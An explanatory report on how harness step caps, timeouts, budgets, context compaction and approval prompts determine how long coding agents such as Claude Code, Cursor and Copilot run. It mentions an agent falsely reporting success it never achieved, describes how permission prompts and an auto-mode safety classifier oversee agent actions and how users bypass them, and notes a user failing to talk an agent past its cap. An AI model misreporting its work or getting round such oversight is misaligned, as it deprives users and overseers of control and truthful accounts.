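# How harness limits, timeouts and context compaction determine how long AI agents run

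## What ends an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software, such as a file reader, a command line or a web search. Writing and repairing code is the largest use so far, and well-known coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. A person types a request, and the agent works on it alone for anywhere from ten seconds to many hours before it stops. The longest recorded runs have grown considerably since 2025. Explaining this growth requires knowing what makes an agent stop.

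### The loop

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs other software to open files and run programs for it. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

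Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a package that lets programmers build the Claude Code loop into their own products, includes an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass, Claude, the model, requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. On the second, Claude requests the contents of two files. On the third, it edits the code and has the tests run again, and they pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence and requests nothing more, so the loop ends.

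Each of those four passes is a step, made up of one model call, the tool action it requests, and the result. A turn is everything the agent does between two human inputs, so the whole job here is one turn. Run length is how long a turn lasts, in steps (four here) or in minutes.

Real work takes many more steps than that. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 with 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions, or about 59 calls per session. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues logged about 350,000 steps in roughly 4,300 sessions of their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex, or about 81 steps per session. A session is a whole conversation that can contain several turns, so these averages don't measure the length of a single run, but they give an idea of the scale.

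Codex sends the whole history again at every step because each request to the model starts from nothing. Engineers measure the history's size in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each a few characters long. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle at once, counting both input and output. In the Copilot sample, the total came to 95 trillion tokens, or about 125,000 per call. Most of that was repetition, and within a turn the servers could reuse earlier processing for 90% of the text on average.

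De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines a harness by four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control mechanism that works regardless of what the model does. Limits are one kind of control mechanism. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) explicitly lists "when execution may stop" among the things a harness determines.

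### "Max turns" usually means steps

Anthropic and OpenAI both use "turn" to mean either a single step or a whole run. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the setting `max_turns` caps steps, or passes through the loop. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, measures a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. OpenAI's Agents SDK also has a `max_turns` setting, and OpenAI's *Runner* reference defines a turn as "one AI invocation", which is again a step. OpenAI's *Running agents* guide, however, treats a whole run as one turn, as Bolin does for Codex. TanStack, a web toolkit, has a similar cap with a clearer name, *maxIterations*. It counts model calls rather than tool calls, since one model call can request many tools in parallel.

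Someone who sets `max_turns` to 50 and expects fifty exchanges with the agent gets fifty model calls. At 20 seconds each, that is under 17 minutes of work. The closing message also counts toward the limit. In the test-fixing job, a cap of two would have stopped the run before the edit. A cap of three would have let Claude repair the code and see the tests pass, but the run would still have ended with an error before Claude could report the result.

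Sources differ on whether a message sent while an agent is working starts a new turn. In OpenAI's hosted Agents API, such a message steers the current turn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code usage logs, treats every human input as the boundary of a turn. The same hour of work could therefore appear as one long turn in one data set and as several short ones in another.

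### The ways a run can end

A run ends when the task is done, the agent asks a question, a person interrupts, or an error occurs. Otherwise, it ends when it reaches its step cap, timeout or budget, or fills the context window.

The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, whether or not it has finished the task. Bolin notes that this closing message may well be a follow-up question. Even when the model reports that it has finished, the task may not have succeeded. OpenAI warns programmers that a completed turn does not guarantee that every tool worked, and de Macedo starts with an agent that hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened.

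Many harnesses hold back a risky command until a person approves it. OpenAI's guide treats this wait as a pause in the same run, which should later resume from its saved state. Some measurements of run length include the waiting time and others don't.

OpenAI's *Prompting* guide for Codex lists only two ways the loop can end: the task is complete, or the user cancels. This is what a user sees when no limit stops the run first.

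Errors often don't end a run. If a user denies a tool call, the Agent SDK passes the rejection to Claude as the result of the call, and Claude typically tries another approach. A timeout on a single command can work in the same way. In the Python version of OpenAI's *Running agents* guide, a tool that exceeds its time limit raises an exception only if the programmer has chosen that behaviour. A timeout on the whole session, or on the sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent works), does reliably end the run. Failures of the model call itself, such as an outage of the provider's server or a refusal on safety grounds, are more serious, but a harness may still retry or switch to another model.

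SDKs also differ in what they do when a run reaches its step cap. Anthropic's returns a result marked as an error, while OpenAI's raises an exception unless the programmer has supplied a substitute closing message. Anthropic's SDK has no cap by default, so its loop continues until Claude finishes unless the programmer sets one. Anthropic's servers run a separate loop, with its own cap, for tools that Anthropic hosts, such as web search. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the default limit of that loop as 10 iterations per request, after which the server returns a paused response. The run ends there unless the harness sends the response back to continue the work.

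An agent can spend more than its budget because the Agent SDK can count the cost of a response only after it arrives. Spending can pass the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main one) spend before they stop. When a programmer sends several messages in one conversation, the step count resets with each one, but the spending total carries over. A tenth request can therefore reach the spending cap after three steps because the first nine were expensive.

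Finally, a run can end when the context window fills up and cuts off the model's response. A harness can prevent this through compaction, which replaces older history with a summary so that the agent can continue. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which tests agents on a common harness design, describes a check that is broadly the same in Claude Code, Codex and others. After each tool result, the harness measures the history and compacts it if it exceeds a threshold.

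Some harnesses record why a run ended. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate codes for reaching the limit on steps, output tokens or total tokens, and for filling the context window. These records are useful because a run's duration alone doesn't show what stopped it.

### Run length as a minimum

Each possible ending has a time at which it would come if nothing else came first. The run lasts until the earliest of them:

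run length = min(task done, question, interruption, error, step cap, timeout, budget, full context window)

The limit that ends a run is its binding limit. The others are slack, so changing them slightly or removing them would not affect that run. If the agent finishes before reaching any limit, all of them are slack.

Comparing the limits requires converting them all to time. Multiplying a step cap by the seconds per step gives a time limit, as does dividing a budget by the cost per minute. In an invented example, an agent takes 20 seconds per step, spends $0.10 a minute and needs 70 minutes to finish its task. Nobody interrupts it, and it has no questions.

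| What would stop the run | Setting | Steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context window | 120 steps of history | 120 | 40 |
| Budget | $5 | 150 | 50 |
| Session timeout | 60 minutes | 180 | 60 |
| Step cap | 200 steps | 200 | 67 |
| Task done | – | 210 | 70 |

With every limit in place, the run ends at 40 minutes, when the context window fills. Suppose the programmers add compaction that works perfectly and costs nothing. The context window no longer limits the run, but the run gains only 10 minutes because the budget runs out at 50. Raising the budget to $50 would pay for another 450 minutes, but the session timeout ends the run after 10 of them. If the timeout is also removed, the run reaches the step cap at 67 minutes. Removing the step cap as well lets the agent finish at 70 minutes, after which changing the limits can't lengthen the run.

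If the same changes are made in the opposite order, removing the step cap has no effect, because the run still ends at 40 minutes. Removing the timeout and raising the budget have no effect either. Adding compaction then lengthens the run from 40 minutes to 70. Compaction accounts for all 30 minutes gained in this order but only 10 in the first, although both orders start and end with the same software. Attributing longer runs to a particular feature therefore requires knowing which other limits were not constraining the run when that feature was added.

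Real runs are less regular than this example. The cost per minute may vary, since the prompt grows with every step. Compaction requires an extra model call and can lose details, which may make the task longer. The model's speed also affects how many minutes a run lasts. If the model in the example took 10 seconds a step, the context window would still fill at step 120, but after 20 minutes instead of 40. The agent would have done the same work in half the time, so it matters whether run length is given in steps or minutes.

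### Why a time horizon is not a run length

The best-known measure of how long agents can work is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. It is the length of task that an agent completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human rather than how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. It averages the times of their successful attempts, then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

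GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes means that METR would expect it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long, not that it worked for that long itself. METR does not publish the agents' own times, since these vary too much with the provider and the setup. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. A better model could therefore have a longer time horizon and shorter runs on the same tasks.

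METR's test runs have their own token and time limits, and its staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. If a limit stops the agent on tasks it would otherwise have solved, the measured time horizon comes out too low.

### The longest 0.1% of turns

Most turns are short, so the reported growth in duration does not show up in a typical one. In Claude Code, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled to over 45 minutes.

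A one-hour session timeout doesn't affect a turn that takes 45 seconds. Limits that long can only cut off the longest turns, so the effect of lifting them would show up there too. But the longest turns are a small share of all use, so they can also get longer when a small group of people start giving their agents bigger jobs, even if the software hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 its staff at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of Codex turns a day. The percentile ranks users, not turns, and since a day has 24 hours, each user's total must be a sum over agents working in parallel. The figure therefore doesn't show how long any single run lasted.

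Growth in the longest turns could come from almost any of the factors that can end a run. The harness sets the caps and timeouts and determines what happens when the context window fills. The model affects how many steps a task takes, how fast they go and how often the agent stops to ask the user. Users choose the tasks, decide when to step in, and can change many of the limits themselves. Anthropic concludes in its study that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". That is surely right, but it leaves open how much of the growth comes from the harness, how much from better models, and how much from users who let their agents carry on.

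## Claude Code: the longest turns nearly doubled in three months

The evidence that Claude Code runs have become longer comes mostly from one chart in Anthropic's autonomy study. The chart shows the seven-day rolling average of the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in interactive sessions, where a person types the requests. This figure rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat starting in mid-January.

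Nearly every percentile below the 99th, including the median, stayed about the same. Anthropic attributes this to the steady arrival of new users, who tend to give Claude less freedom.

The growth involves very few turns. In telemetry that Jellyfish Research collected in spring 2026, 1% of turns lasted longer than 27 minutes and 0.1% longer than 94 minutes, so turns 3.5 times as long were ten times as rare. If long turns became rarer at a similar rate in Anthropic's data, turns of more than 45 minutes went from about one in 3,000 to one in 1,000, an increase of about two turns in every 3,000.

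Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6, for example, generates text 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. More ambitious jobs lengthen turns, and the chart shows only the net effect.

### Smooth growth across model releases

Anthropic argues that better models alone don't explain the increase, because the curve rose smoothly instead of jumping at each model launch. It suggests that experienced users also came to trust the tool, people gave it more ambitious tasks, and the product itself improved.

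Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code shows only three model launches around this time at which a jump could have appeared. Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, at the start of the rise. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, followed on 15 October, and the more capable Opus 4.5 on 24 November.

Opus 4.5 also reached people gradually. The cheaper Pro plan didn't include it until 3 December, and the model's thinking mode became the default on 12 December. A seven-day average would spread even an overnight jump over a week. People also need time to learn what a new model can do before they give it longer jobs. The lack of jumps therefore rules out a large effect on release day, but a better model could still have had a large effect over several weeks.

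Anthropic's figures on its own staff suggest that capability did improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks employees gave it, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The harness and the employees' experience with it also changed over those months, so the gains can't be attributed to the model alone.

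Harness updates are even harder to spot on a chart than model launches. The changelog lists 55 releases from October to December 2025, or about one every 40 hours. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 385 versions between April 2025 and early September 2026. If a few dozen of these each lengthened a small number of turns, the percentile would climb in steps too small to see. Users' growing trust would produce the same smooth curve, so its smoothness doesn't help determine whether the harness or the users caused the rise.

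### What changed in the harness

The table below lists changes from Anthropic's changelog that could have affected long turns, along with changes to models and usage limits. The last column is an inference from how each change works, because the changelog gives no measurements. A hook is a user's own check or script that the harness runs at a set point, such as when Claude is about to finish. In plan mode, Claude proposes a plan for approval before it edits anything.

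| Date | Harness | Models and usage limits | Likely effect on long turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sep 2025 | Relaunch, with a command to undo code changes | Sonnet 4.5 | Unclear |
| 15 Oct | Long shell commands move to the background; before, Claude Code killed them | Haiku 4.5 | Longer |
| 18 Oct | New tool for asking the user questions, and more questions in plan mode | – | Shorter |
| 20 Oct | Sandbox mode for shell commands | – | Longer, if sandboxed commands skip approval |
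| 27 Oct | Claude can resume earlier subagents | – | Either |
| 30 Oct | Stop hooks in which a model judges whether Claude may finish | – | Longer |
| 31 Oct | Fix for compaction failing on oversized histories | – | Longer |
| 14 Nov | More git commands run without approval | – | Longer |
| 18 Nov | Hooks can answer permission requests | – | Longer |
| 24 Nov | Plan mode executes plans more thoroughly | Opus 4.5; new usage limits | Longer |
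| 3 Dec | – | Opus 4.5 joins the Pro plan | Longer |
| 6 Dec | Background agents | – | Either |
| 10 Dec | Instant compaction; background agents and commands can wake the main agent | – | Either |
| 12 Dec | – | Opus 4.5 thinks by default | Longer |
| 7 Jan 2026 | Fewer approval prompts for complex shell commands | – | Longer |
| 9 Jan | Time limit for tool hooks rises from 60 seconds to 10 minutes | – | Longer |

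The change of 15 October is the clearest case of a lifted limit. Before it, the command timeout stopped any test suite that ran too long, and Claude had to carry on without the result. Afterwards, the tests could finish in the background while Claude waited or did something else.

Slow commands like this take up much of the time agents spend on tools. In logs of Claude Code and Codex published by SyFI, a University of Washington project, tool calls longer than a minute make up only 3.4% of calls but 83.6% of total tool time. Letting such calls finish would make a few turns much longer without changing the median, which matches the pattern in Anthropic's chart. But without durations from just before and after the change, we can't tell how much of the growth it caused.

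Compaction is a weaker explanation for the longer turns. Claude Code has compacted conversations automatically since at least April 2025, so a full context window already didn't have to end a run. Compaction became instant in December, but that removed a pause, which if anything shortens a turn. The October fix may have kept some conversations from getting stuck, but the changelog doesn't show how common that problem was.

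The release of Opus 4.5 is also hard to interpret because Anthropic changed subscribers' Claude Code usage limits on the same day, to give them room to try the new model. The change apparently raised the limits, so if long turns became more common in the following weeks, either the better model or the higher limits could be responsible.

The smoothness argument also applies to the harness. If moving slow commands to the background had doubled the longest turns by itself, the chart should show a jump in mid-October. Users install updates at different times, which would blur the jump, but they also switch to new models at different times.

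### The holidays and the January dip

The changelog lists no releases between 19 December and 7 January, and no new model came out in those weeks, but the curve peaked in early January. If it rose as steadily over the holidays as Anthropic describes, new software probably explains little of the last part of the rise. Some people may have updated late, and Anthropic can change things on its servers without releasing a new version of Claude Code, but the obvious difference is that people had time off.

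Anthropic suggests the dip may have occurred because people returned to work after the holidays and moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks. If so, the holidays had raised the January figure, and some of the near-doubling was seasonal, because the comparison runs from an ordinary working week in September to the end of a holiday.

Its other explanation is that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers produced half of all turns and none of the long ones, the 99.9th percentile would drop from 45 minutes to about 31, even if existing users didn't change their behavior. This rough calculation assumes a tail shaped like Jellyfish's. The actual dip seems to have been much smaller, because Anthropic puts the percentile at about 42 minutes elsewhere in the study, presumably after the dip.

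The percentile was below its peak when Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, just after the January harness updates had removed more approval prompts. So the series can fall while the software improves, because different people are using it. The same effect probably hid some of the growth in autumn, when new users were also joining in large numbers. A chart that followed the same users from September to February would be far more informative.

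### Approval prompts as a limit and as a sign of trust

During the study period, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. It interprets the gradual increase as growing trust, though it adds that some users may have been adjusting the settings to their liking.

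An agent's run stops at an approval prompt until someone answers. Researchers can also use the prompt to measure trust, because switching it off shows that the user is willing to let Claude carry on. But a new user who leaves it on may be cautious or may not have found the setting yet, and both look the same in the data.

The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Part of the rise from 20% to 40% could therefore come from lighter users dropping out of the comparison rather than from users becoming more trusting.

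Trust may grow with each user's experience without having grown across the whole user base between October and January, because new users kept joining. For trust to raise the 99.9th percentile, experienced users had to start enough very long turns to outweigh the short ones that newcomers added. That is possible, since the percentile depends on so few long turns, but the auto-approval figures don't show it directly.

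Small changes to approval prompts can lengthen runs without any change in users' trust. Suppose a user has pre-approved all but one in 20 actions and walks away. At 20 seconds per action, the agent works for just under seven minutes on average before it hits a prompt. If an update halves the share of actions that need approval, the average rises to about 13 minutes. The updates of 14 November and 7 January worked this way, by letting more shell commands run without approval.

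Approval settings might also change the measured length of a turn without the agent doing any more work. Anthropic's definition of a turn doesn't make clear whether the clock stops at a permission prompt. If the clock keeps running, a user who takes an hour to answer adds an hour to the turn, and switching off the prompts makes turns shorter. If a prompt ends the turn, switching them off joins several short turns into one long one.

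Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every action to watching for trouble. This seems plausible, because users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer redirect Claude by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it.

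Longer turns could explain part of the increase, though. If experienced users have longer turns, they have more time in each one to interrupt, even if they do so no more often per minute. They may also be giving Claude harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of interruptions, the user acted as a timeout, stepping in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

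Claude also ends turns by asking for clarification, which it did more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. So as users move on to harder tasks, more turns end in a question, which works against the growth in the longest runs.

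### From manual approval to auto mode

Anthropic later replaced the default. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a new permission setting, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, first as a preview for the Team plan. It explains that under the old default, a user couldn't start a large task and walk away, because every file write and shell command needed approval. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

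When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. An unattended run can therefore still stop at a prompt, but only after several blocked actions, whereas a single shell command used to be enough.

Auto mode became available to everyone in July and, from 14 August, was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set a different default kept it. Elsewhere auto mode started as an option, and a terminal session still begins in Manual mode unless something else determines the setting. These changes all came after January 2026, so auto mode did not contribute to the near-doubling that Anthropic reported.

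Many users were already avoiding permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without a prompt. A new default can't add much running time for users who have already removed the prompts.

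The same announcement gives reason to doubt that approvals measure trust. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably harmless, but in an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual prompts, and only 13.6% caught it. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer. Still, the drop looks more like fatigue than confidence in Claude, and fatigue would also give users a good reason to turn the prompts off permanently.

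Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, but it doesn't give run lengths from before and after the change. Its evidence is that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one user describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and says only auto mode makes this possible. Bypassing permissions would also have allowed it, but without auto mode's check on what the agent does.

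With the new default, auto-approval also no longer measures trust the way it did in the February study. Before August, a Pro user who left the settings alone got prompts and counted as cautious, but the same user now gets auto mode without choosing it. In November 2026 Anthropic added an option that automatically refuses any action that would normally wait for approval and lets the turn continue. With that setting, the run no longer stops to wait for an absent user, though the agent may not be able to finish the job.

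### Jellyfish's telemetry from spring 2026

Jellyfish Research's figures come from companies whose Claude Code telemetry it collects. Its 99.9th percentile is 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. The two figures measure different things, so the difference is not evidence of another doubling within a few months.

Jellyfish's durations include time when Claude Code was idle. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a check every ten minutes and otherwise did nothing, "almost as a 'bot'". Anthropic had added `/loop`, a command for this kind of repeated checking, to Claude Code on 7 March. Jellyfish also didn't distinguish interactive sessions from ones run automatically by a script, whereas Anthropic's chart covers only interactive use.

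Jellyfish's median of one minute is roughly compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds, because Jellyfish's formula adds one minute to every duration and so can't produce a lower value. The two data sets differ in the longest durations, where idle time and automated runs matter most.

The number of code commits better indicates how much work the long turns contain. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits, about 20 times as many as turns below the 90th percentile. But a turn at the 99.9th percentile lasts 94 times as long as the median turn. Much of the extra time probably goes into waiting or work that takes many steps before there is anything to commit.

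Jellyfish also reports that 83% of turns in the top 0.1% had little human supervision, compared with 9% of those below the 90th percentile. It defines supervision as the share of a turn during which a person is active. Thirty seconds of typing is half of a one-minute turn but about 0.5% of a 94-minute one, so long turns would score low even if people didn't trust Claude more with them.

One of its charts separates Opus 4.6 from the newer Opus 4.7. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it started lower, jumped to over 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, and settled near 90 by late April. Anthropic didn't see this kind of jump in its overall figures. Combining all models can hide it, because only some users switch in any given week.

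The jump doesn't show that Opus 4.7 could sustain longer runs, however. The first people to try a new model are likely to be enthusiasts who bring big projects to it. There are also few turns to measure in the first days, so a handful of very long ones can move the 99.9th percentile a lot. After the spike, Opus 4.7 fell back within the older model's range. Jellyfish suggests that users explore each new model until they have a feel for it, which would explain both the spike and the drop that followed.

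The dates are a problem too. Jellyfish's chart has Opus 4.7 starting in mid-March, but Anthropic's changelog has it arriving on 16 April. Unless some customers had early access, either the dates or the model labels are wrong. This matters because the harness changed around both dates:

- On 13 March, a context window of one million tokens became the default for Opus 4.6 on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans.
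- On 7 April, the default effort level, which governs how much the model thinks and does, went from medium to high for Team, Enterprise and API users.
- On 16 April, Max subscribers gained auto mode when using Opus 4.7, and the model came with a new, higher effort level.

The larger context window arrived during the weeks that Jellyfish covers, but well after the near-doubling that Anthropic reported. The longest Opus 4.6 turns did not become lastingly longer afterwards. If the context window had limited many of these turns, enlarging it should have visibly lengthened them. Perhaps it hadn't limited them, because Claude Code could already compact its history and continue. However, the chart covers only about two months, and the 70–100 minute range is wide enough to hide a modest effect.

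### Counting actions instead of minutes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts the actions Claude takes after each prompt, which is closer to run length in steps and avoids distortions from idle time and model speed. Claude averaged around 10 actions per prompt and occasionally took more than 100. Because the average covers all seven months, it doesn't show whether runs became longer.

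It does show that people were using Claude Code for different things. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, such as deploying it, running data pipelines or monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. The average task's estimated value, based on what a freelancer might charge, rose by 27%, though Anthropic warns that these estimates are coarse. The increase supports the idea that users were taking on bigger jobs. Deployments and pipelines also involve a lot of waiting, which lengthens a turn however capable the model is.

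The study also compares users by how well they seem to know the subject of the task. Novices set off about five actions per prompt and experts about 12, which is 140% more. But when Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9%, or about 41% in total. Most of the gap is therefore associated with what experts work on and which models they use. The February figures on auto-approval and interruptions were not adjusted this way, so the effect of experience on trust may be much smaller than the rise from 20% to 40% suggests.

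## Cursor and VS Code: caps on steps before the editor asks to continue

Anthropic's SDK, which packages the Claude Code loop, has no step cap by default, so a rising cap probably doesn't explain why Claude Code's longest turns grew. Cursor is a code editor built around an AI agent, and Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's editor, in which GitHub Copilot can work as an agent. Both editors, by contrast, started with a low cap on how many calls the agent could make before it stopped and waited for the user to tell it to continue.

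### Cursor: from 10 tool calls to no limit

Early on, Cursor capped its agent at 10 tool calls because the agent was still experimental, according to a stop message that a user quoted in the Cursor forum thread *Get rid of agent limit*. Cursor later raised the cap to 25. According to another forum thread, *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, users of versions before 0.46 had to type "continue", while later versions had a resume option under the chat.

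Some users tried to persuade the agent to keep going. One repeatedly told it that the limit had been lifted, but this did not work. The harness enforced the cap, so chat messages could not change it.

The cap also affected how quickly subscribers used up their allowance of requests, because one request covered up to 25 tool calls and resuming used another. In *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a user objected that the cap therefore made little sense as a way to save money, since anyone could immediately use another request for 25 more calls.

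In mid-2025 Cursor changed its Pro plan so that each user drew on a monthly pool of usage. Dan Perks of Cursor explained in the same thread that users on the new pricing now got 200 tool calls, because a longer run would use up more of their pool. Team plans and older Pro subscriptions stayed at 25. The same model working on the same task in the same editor could therefore stop much earlier for one user than for another because they were on different plans.

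According to Cursor's current documentation, the agent can make any number of tool calls during a task. Cursor raised its step cap from 10 to 25, then to 200, and then removed it. The user's spending limit now partly replaces the cap.

Cursor has also made other stops less likely. Its agent can now ask a clarifying question and keep reading files, editing and running commands while it waits for the answer. A user can also redirect the agent without interrupting its work, by sending a message that arrives at its next tool call. Because both changes can lengthen runs, the cap's effect would be hard to isolate even in a careful before-and-after comparison of Cursor's run lengths.

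### VS Code: 25 requests by default

Agent mode reached the stable version of VS Code in spring 2025, according to the *March 2025 (version 1.99)* release notes. A setting called `chat.agent.maxRequests` caps the number of steps the agent can take before the editor asks to continue, and VS Code's *AI settings reference* gives its default as 25. Users can change it, and one suggestion for people tired of pressing "continue" was to set it to 250.

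The two editors' caps of 25 may not have been equal. Cursor counted tool calls, whereas VS Code's setting, judging by its name and description, counts requests to the model. A model that asks for five files at once uses five of its 25 tool calls but only one of its 25 requests. A cap on tool calls therefore stops an agent sooner if it makes calls in parallel. Terms vary even within VS Code. In *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Kasper (2026) calls the same kind of check a "tool-call limit". Kasper also calls a step a "round" and the whole exchange, from the user's message to the final response, a "turn".

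It's also unclear whether the documented default cap of 25 still applies to every new session. Microsoft will remove VS Code's original harness, called Local, in February 2027. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* recommends the Copilot harness instead, which other GitHub Copilot products share. The entry for the cap doesn't specify a harness, and the comparison of the harnesses doesn't mention a cap.

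With the move from the Local harness to the Copilot harness, closing the editor window no longer has to stop the agent. It can keep working as long as the background process that hosts it is running. A long run that would have ended when someone closed the editor for the day might now finish overnight.

VS Code has also added ways to keep the agent going. In spring 2026 GitHub (2026) announced a preview of Autopilot, a permission level at which the agent approves its own actions, retries after errors and works until the task is complete. In an experimental version, a second model judges after each stretch of work whether the request is complete, instead of leaving that to the agent, and guides the next stretch. Programmers can get a similar effect with stop hooks like those in Claude Code. Autopilot isn't the default, so its effect on run length depends on how many users choose it, and those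 users probably already have longer jobs in mind.

### Error, question or wrap-up

When an agent reached the cap, Cursor and VS Code asked the user whether to continue. The agent lost no work, because its history was still there when the user clicked the button, but it could continue only if someone was there to click. At 20 seconds a step, an agent with a cap of 25 steps stopped after a little over eight minutes and did nothing more until the user came back.

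Frameworks for building agents more often raise an error, because a person may not be watching. The program that started the agent has to handle the error, but it can't always recover the work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a programmer described runs that hit the cap after apparently doing some of the work. The programmer could not recover the final output or the last tool result, and catching the error and trying one more step produced the same error.

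OpenAI allows a substitute message, such as an apology and a request to narrow the question. The user at least gets a reply, but it's the same whether the agent had barely started or was one step from finishing.

The remaining option is to let the agent give a final answer when it reaches the limit. Cognipeer's *Limits and Token Management* describes a harness that skips any tool calls over the limit, records in the history that it skipped them, and adds a message telling the model to finalize its answer. The agent framework Agno makes the extra calls fail without crashing the run. In its example, an agent with a limit of one tool call must find Tesla's share price and then the latest news about the company. The second lookup fails, but the agent can still report the price. This approach suits research questions, where a partial answer is useful, better than it suits code, where a partial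 change can leave a program broken.

The Strands Agents harness checks the cap only at the start of a step, so any tools the model has already requested finish first. When the cap has been reached, the harness returns the history with a stop code. The calling program can then restart the agent from that point with a higher limit, without a person having to press "continue".

The defaults of four frameworks differ both in size and in what happens when the agent reaches them:

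| Framework | Default cap | What it counts | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 (version 0.6.0) | Model calls | Error, or a prepared message |
| Claude Agent SDK | None | Steps | Result marked as an error |
| Strands Agents | None | Steps | Normal return with a stop code |
| Camunda AI Agent connector | 10 | Model calls | Error |

The OpenAI figure comes from a copy of the SDK's reference that Tessl hosts. Camunda makes software for automating business processes. In *AI Agent connector Restriction*, a user, volodya327, reported hitting Camunda's cap with a very simple test diagram. A default of 10 makes more sense for an agent that handles one stage of an office workflow than for one that repairs software, which can use 10 steps just reading the relevant files.

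In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, programmers build an agent as a graph of connected operations, and the cap applies instead to steps through that graph. In a simple agent with one operation for the model and one for its tools, a model call and the tool action that follows it take two graph steps, so a cap of 50 allows only about 25 steps of the agent loop. When the run uses up its cap, it stops with a *GraphRecursionError*.

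### How a cap splits one job into several turns

Caps also affect the records that researchers use to measure run length. Suppose an agent needs 60 tool calls to finish a task, makes one call per step and takes 20 seconds for each. The user tells it to continue at every cap, and it resumes where it left off. A turn lasts from one human input to the next, so each "continue" starts a new one. The last column below assumes that the user checks the screen only every 30 minutes.

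| Cap | Turns in the log (tool calls) | Longest turn | Total working time | Time until the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25, 25, 10 | 8 min | 20 min | 63 min |
| 50 | 50, 10 | 17 min | 20 min | 33 min |
| 200 | 60 | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |

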